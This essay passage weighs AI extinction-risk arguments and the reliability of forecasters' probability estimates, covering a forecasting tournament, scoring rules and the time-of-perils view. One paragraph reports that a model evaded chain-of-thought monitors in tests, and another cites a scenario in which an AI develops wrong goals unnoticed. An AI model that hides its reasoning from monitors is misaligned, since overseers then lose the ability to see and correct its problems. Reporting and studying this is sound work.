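Bartha's standard for analogies requires anyone using the evolution analogy to show that whatever separated our desires from reproduction could also operate in AI training. Yudkowsky and Soares have a plausible candidate, which is that many different desires can produce the same behaviour while conditions stay the same. Nobody has shown that gradient descent prevents this. But evolution has produced only one species that can build computers, so we are again reasoning from a sample of one. The human case shows that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want another, though this falls far short of showing that friendly goals are "vanishingly unlikely", as the book puts it.

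### A second chance

The book's other disputed premise is that engineers will get only one try. They can test their ideas while AIs are too weak to kill us, but the ideas have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sudden jump between these two stages. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them, as they have with cars, planes and earlier AIs.

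S.K. answers with the forecast *AI 2027*, in which an AI of intermediate ability develops the wrong goals and nobody notices. The scenario shows that the gradual approach requires problems to become visible before they become fatal, though it isn't evidence that such a failure will happen.

That premise is easier to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed for long tasks, which the company's staff used on a limited basis. It failed in new ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew it, wrote new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Barnett and colleagues could cite this as an example of their method working. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the tests had missed the problem, and that OpenAI could fix it only because the failures did little harm.

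People can see problems only if they can monitor the AI. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, though mostly in tests where researchers had told it to. So a capable model may be able to hide a problem, but these tests don't show that it would choose to. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. None of this is evidence about whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity or would have a reason to keep us alive.

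Suppose someone gives each of the book's four premises a probability of 50 per cent. One premise is that engineers will get no second chance, and this person thinks a model is twice as likely to be able to evade monitors if that premise is true as if it is false. Learning that a model can evade monitors would then raise the premise to 67 per cent and the conclusion from about 6 to about 8 per cent. For someone who started with 95 per cent for each premise, the same evidence would raise the conclusion from 81 to about 84 per cent. The evidence should make both people slightly more confident in the conclusion.

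Both sides could follow Popper's advice by saying, before the next results come in, what would change their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares could say what findings about the inside of an AI would make them less worried about its goals. Barnett and colleagues could say how many serious problems would have to get past a company's tests, and in how capable a model, before they stopped expecting trial and error to be enough.

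## What are probability estimates for unprecedented outcomes worth?

People deciding how to respond to a danger often ask for a probability, such as a 3 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. Nobody can get such a number by counting the civilisations that have died out. Most research on these estimates has been about artificial intelligence, but the main difficulties are the same for any outcome that has never happened.

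Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider how a forecaster could defend such an estimate to a sceptic. The forecaster might use a reference class of similar past cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers they compare. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for a reference class to give us a probability. Freitas-Groff's estimates give this view some support, since they varied more than a thousandfold depending on how reference classes were chosen and combined.

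The forecaster might instead calculate the probability from a theory. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a man at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Physicists can do something similar for asteroids. For AI, people have estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain, but we can't work out from that whether anyone would lose control of such a machine.

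Finally, the forecaster might ask us to trust an estimate because of their good record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is excellent at forecasting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't believe it, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to a very different kind. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of extinction by AI are guesses, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on guesses that reasonable people can reject.

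That conclusion is partly about politics. A doctor with no time for tests has to act on a guess, and some doctors guess better than others. So we should also ask how people arrive at these estimates and how accurate the same people have been on questions that already have answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast dangers to humanity from June to October 2022. Some were experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods. Everyone first forecast in private, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. The organisers paid cash prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

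Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the others' forecasts, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. The idea is that careful people who look for the truth will tend to reach similar answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works when there is little evidence to find, because more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth.

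In the median forecasts for 2100, a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes outcomes that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

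The medians don't show how much the members of each group disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, people who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.088 per cent. The lower estimates may be more reliable, but superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and have often discussed forecasts with each other.

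The experts may not have been typical either. Commenters on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

### Months of argument

The organisers hoped that people would persuade each other, but few changed their minds. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director. Karger says that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI fell from 6 to 3 per cent during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 per cent. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts'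 median was still about eight times as high. Karger adds that news about AI safety may have caused some of the change.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support of this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

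The institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the question. The worried half put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent and the sceptics at 0.1 per cent. Their estimates hardly changed, although Karger thinks that by the end they understood each other's arguments well. They also looked for events by 2030 that might settle the disagreement, but they expected the best one they found to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

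The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the death of half of humanity, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. But this agreement isn't necessarily a sign of knowledge, since neither group had better evidence about the year 3000 than about 2100.

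Another result should make us more suspicious of these estimates. When the institute surveyed several hundred members of the public, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was 2 per cent, between the experts' and superforecasters' answers. Researchers then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. In a later survey, the researchers removed the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest probability among those that remained.

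These people may have meant only "very unlikely" and not known which number to use. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them would probably be smaller, but Karger said the institute hadn't yet tried the experiment on them. If their answers fell by a factor even a hundredth as large, the experts' 3 per cent would become one in 200,000.

### The first questions to come due

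The tournament also asked short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 out of 172 whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but neither did better than simply assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

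Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about green technology and underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. On three other tests of AI, experts had also given the actual result a probability 2 to 3.5 times as high as superforecasters had.

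If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI in general improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four. The results are also evidence about the pace of progress, and someone can be right about that but wrong about whether AI will kill us. The institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term.

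The superforecasters' mistake still matters by their own reasoning, however. Those who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median forecast of 0.225 per cent in the tournament for extinction by AI by 2100. In the survey, their median was 1 per cent on the assumption that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or would transform the world as much. If progress is faster than they expected, they should move some way towards the higher figure.

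### Can a record expose exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long track record wouldn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

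We can score the forecasters with the *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each forecaster for F to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, we would need on the order of a trillion.

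This calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores is then luck, because one of them will have had more surprising events to forecast. If they answered the same questions, as they could in a tournament, they would get identical scores on every question where the true probability was above 1 per cent, and this luck would cancel out.

Let $\epsilon$ be the lowest probability that G ever gives. On the logarithmic score, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of F's lead per question, averaged over all questions, are both about $\epsilon^2/4$. After $N$ questions F's expected lead is $N\mu$, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. For a 95 per cent chance that F is ahead, the expected lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations, so

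$$N\approx\frac{1.645^2\,\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\approx\frac{10.8}{\epsilon^2}$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0.01, this is roughly a hundred thousand questions, about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. The same method gives about 80,000 questions for the Brier score, instead of a trillion.

Only about 1 per cent of those questions would concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and the rest don't help us tell F from G. If we asked only about such unlikely events, a thousand or so questions would be enough. Detecting gross exaggeration would take even fewer. Suppose one person gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, another gives each one in a million, and none of them happens. This has a chance of about 5 per cent if the first person is right and nearly 100 per cent if the second is, so the result is evidence for the second by about 20 to 1.

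So a record can expose exaggeration, but few people have one long enough. The tournament had only 172 questions, and most weren't about very unlikely events. Karger suggests testing people on small risks whose size we know, such as the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge. AI forecasters may also help. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, and they could answer a hundred thousand questions far more easily than a person could. But Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to less ordinary questions. A forecaster who estimates small, known risks very accurately might still be wrong about extinction.

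Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. Someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of their range. But a number near the top may be the right one. If I think there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent, my overall probability should be about 0.5 per cent, even though I think the risk is probably far lower.

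### Longer records, and mistakes in both directions

A few longer-range forecasts are old enough to check. In 1988 and 1997, experts estimated how likely various countries were to get nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, checked these estimates and found that specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

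This shows that expertise can sometimes help people forecast 25 years ahead. But nuclear programmes are slow, and several countries had already built a bomb, so specialists had cases to learn from. Before the 2022 tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about extinction, because feedback is slow and short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

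Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why people might overestimate the danger of AI. For example, those who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why people might underestimate the danger, because they think those who want to restrict AI have the burden of proof. Placing the burden there may be fair in lawmaking, but it doesn't help us find out which way forecasters err.

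Cautious forecasters have recently done worse at predicting the pace of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

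Forecasters have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the speed they predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. The research group Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results and found that most were close. For instance, the median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent, and the actual best was 40.7 per cent.

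Forecasters can extend the trend in AI test scores, but the fate of a civilisation also depends on politics and culture. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that the technical ones mostly held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is one forecaster's record, but it suggests that we shouldn't trust someone's predictions about how governments will respond to AI just because they were right about its abilities.

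### Easier methods and better ones

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods … to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources that estimated the probability of extinction or some other global disaster. About 45 per cent of them, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinions given without direct reference to data, a model or an argument.

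The ratings given to each method are informal. "Rigour" is how well a method uses the available evidence, and "uncertainty" is how well it allows for what we don't know.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments such as the Doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
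| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averages of expert opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees, which map how a system could fail | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also allow for links between failures | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Well-adapted scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |

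A simple model can look more objective than it is. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic. Both used the same model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020) that the easiest methods tend to give the worst results. The table also suggests this, so better estimates will usually take more work. Baum added that people don't always need a probability to make a decision, and that analysts should start from the decisions people face. For the fate of civilisations in general, more work may not be enough, because even a good model needs data.

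### Why give a number at all?

Molly Hickman, a forecaster who worked on the tournament, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", which readers may take to mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. A number is clearer, and it lets us see when people change their minds and check afterwards who was right.

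Her example from politics is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave it a 34 per cent chance of happening before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while some newspapers were still saying that Russia wouldn't invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

Hickman also imagines two people who disagree about extinction by AI. One puts the probability at one in a million and the other at 10 per cent. The first thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will help someone shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. The slip supports her argument,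 because we could not have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat more likely".

A probability estimate doesn't always make someone's view clearer. Lina Khan, then head of the American Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They worry that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, and that policymakers then take only a vague fear from them.

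Hickman is right that stating a number makes a belief easier to discuss and check, but it doesn't make the belief more accurate. Somebody who says "3 per cent" should also explain how they got the figure and how easily they would change it.

### Small chances of vast losses

These estimates matter most in *expected value* reasoning, where people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 1 per cent chance that eight billion people die is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.01 per cent chance is an expected loss of 800,000. Even the smaller expected loss would justify a good deal of spending if the spending worked.

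If we also count everyone who might live in the future, the expected loss can be enormous even if the probability is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

How much is at stake depends on the long-run fate of our civilisation. Suppose it faces a 20 per cent risk of ending in every century, for ever. It would then last four more centuries on average. Removing the whole risk for this century only would raise the average to five. The gain would be one century whatever the constant risk was.

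Now suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century but one in a million per century after that. Philosophers call this the *time of perils* hypothesis. A civilisation that survives this century can expect to last about a million more, so removing this century's risk gains 20 per cent of a million, or 200,000 centuries. Supporters of the hypothesis point out that even a 1 per cent chance that it is true adds 2,000 centuries to the expected gain, far more than the single century from the constant-risk view.

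The philosopher David Thorstad objects to giving a hypothesis like the time of perils a probability of 1 per cent without arguing for it at length. We can easily invent others with equally high stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. We can't give each of them a 1 per cent chance, because at most a hundred mutually exclusive stories can have that probability. The time of perils also combines several strong claims: that the risk is very high now, that it will fall soon and by a factor of many thousands, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years.

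This table shows how much depends on those four claims. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true.

| Probability of each claim | Probability of all four | Expected gain from this hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 1,600 centuries |
| 5% | 1 in 160,000 | 1.25 centuries |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 0.002 centuries |

Supporters reply that confident dismissal needs an argument too. People disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and neither side can expect the other to accept its starting point without argument. The carols are also a poor comparison, because hardly anyone wants to listen to carols for ever, while most people want humanity to survive and will probably keep trying to make it safer.

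This is a good reason to take the time of perils more seriously than the carols. It gives more support to the claim that risk will fall than to the claim that it will stay at one in a million for a million years, because people can want safety and still fail to get it. The hypothesis matters more than the constant-risk view if its probability is above one in 200,000. We would need a lot of evidence to be confident that the probability is lower than that, or that it is as high as 1 per cent. Thorstad also points out that supporters can't use this reasoning repeatedly. If an argument needs three doubtful claims and we give each an independent 1 per cent, the chance that all are true is one in a million.

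### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who finds both 1 per cent and one in a million arbitrary might refuse to choose. The philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Asked how likely the next thing is to be toothpaste, philosophers who favour *imprecise probabilities* would give a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

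Elga disagrees, because a range can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a bet costs you £10 if the next thing out of the bag is toothpaste and wins you £15 if it isn't. If the probability of toothpaste is 80 per cent, you would lose £5 on average. A second bet wins you £15 if it is toothpaste and costs you £10 if it isn't, so at 10 per cent you would lose £7.50 on average. If your range includes both probabilities and you refuse every bet that looks bad somewhere in it, you will refuse both bets, even though taking both would win you £5 whatever came out of the bag.

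Defenders of ranges can answer that you should consider the two bets together, and that you would then take both. This answer works if you know that both bets are coming. It also suggests that a sensible first step in using a range is to look for choices that are better at every probability in it.

### Policies that don't need one estimate to be right

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense under many estimates of the risk and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. To compare such a policy with one that is worthwhile only if the risk is high, suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would be worth two units even without the catastrophe, and would cut its probability by a fifth. Halting a technology would cost 200 units and cut the probability by nine tenths. These figures are invented, but the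 probabilities of 0.38, 3 and 12 per cent come from the tournament.

| Expected loss if the risk is | 0.01% | 0.38% | 3% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 38 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Better defences | −1 (a small gain) | 28 | 238 | 958 |
| Halt the technology | 200 | 204 | 230 | 320 |

Better defences beat doing nothing in every column, so we can choose them over inaction without agreeing on the risk. Halting the technology is the best policy only if the risk is above about 2.9 per cent. In this example, someone who accepted the experts' median would narrowly favour a halt, and someone who accepted the superforecasters' median would strongly oppose one.

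But a policy that is better than nothing at every estimate can still be far from the best. If the risk is really 12 per cent, choosing better defences instead of a halt leaves us 638 units worse off. If it is 0.01 per cent, choosing a halt instead of better defences leaves us about 201 units worse off. Someone who wants to avoid the larger mistake would therefore choose the halt if the range goes up to 12 per cent, and better defences if it stops at 3. A range can be enough to justify acting, but how much we should do may still depend on its upper end. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers made a similar point, asking whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

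We also have to estimate what each policy would do. If halting the technology cut the risk by only a tenth, perhaps because people carried on in secret, it would be worse than doing nothing even at 12 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say restricting AI would probably increase the danger. The same reader asked how they could be confident of that when they think the risk itself is so hard to estimate. The question is fair, because forecasting how a new law will affect an unprecedented risk also requires evidence.

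Some choices hardly depend on the disputed probability. The tournament's participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid different risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although the experts thought extinction by AI eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.
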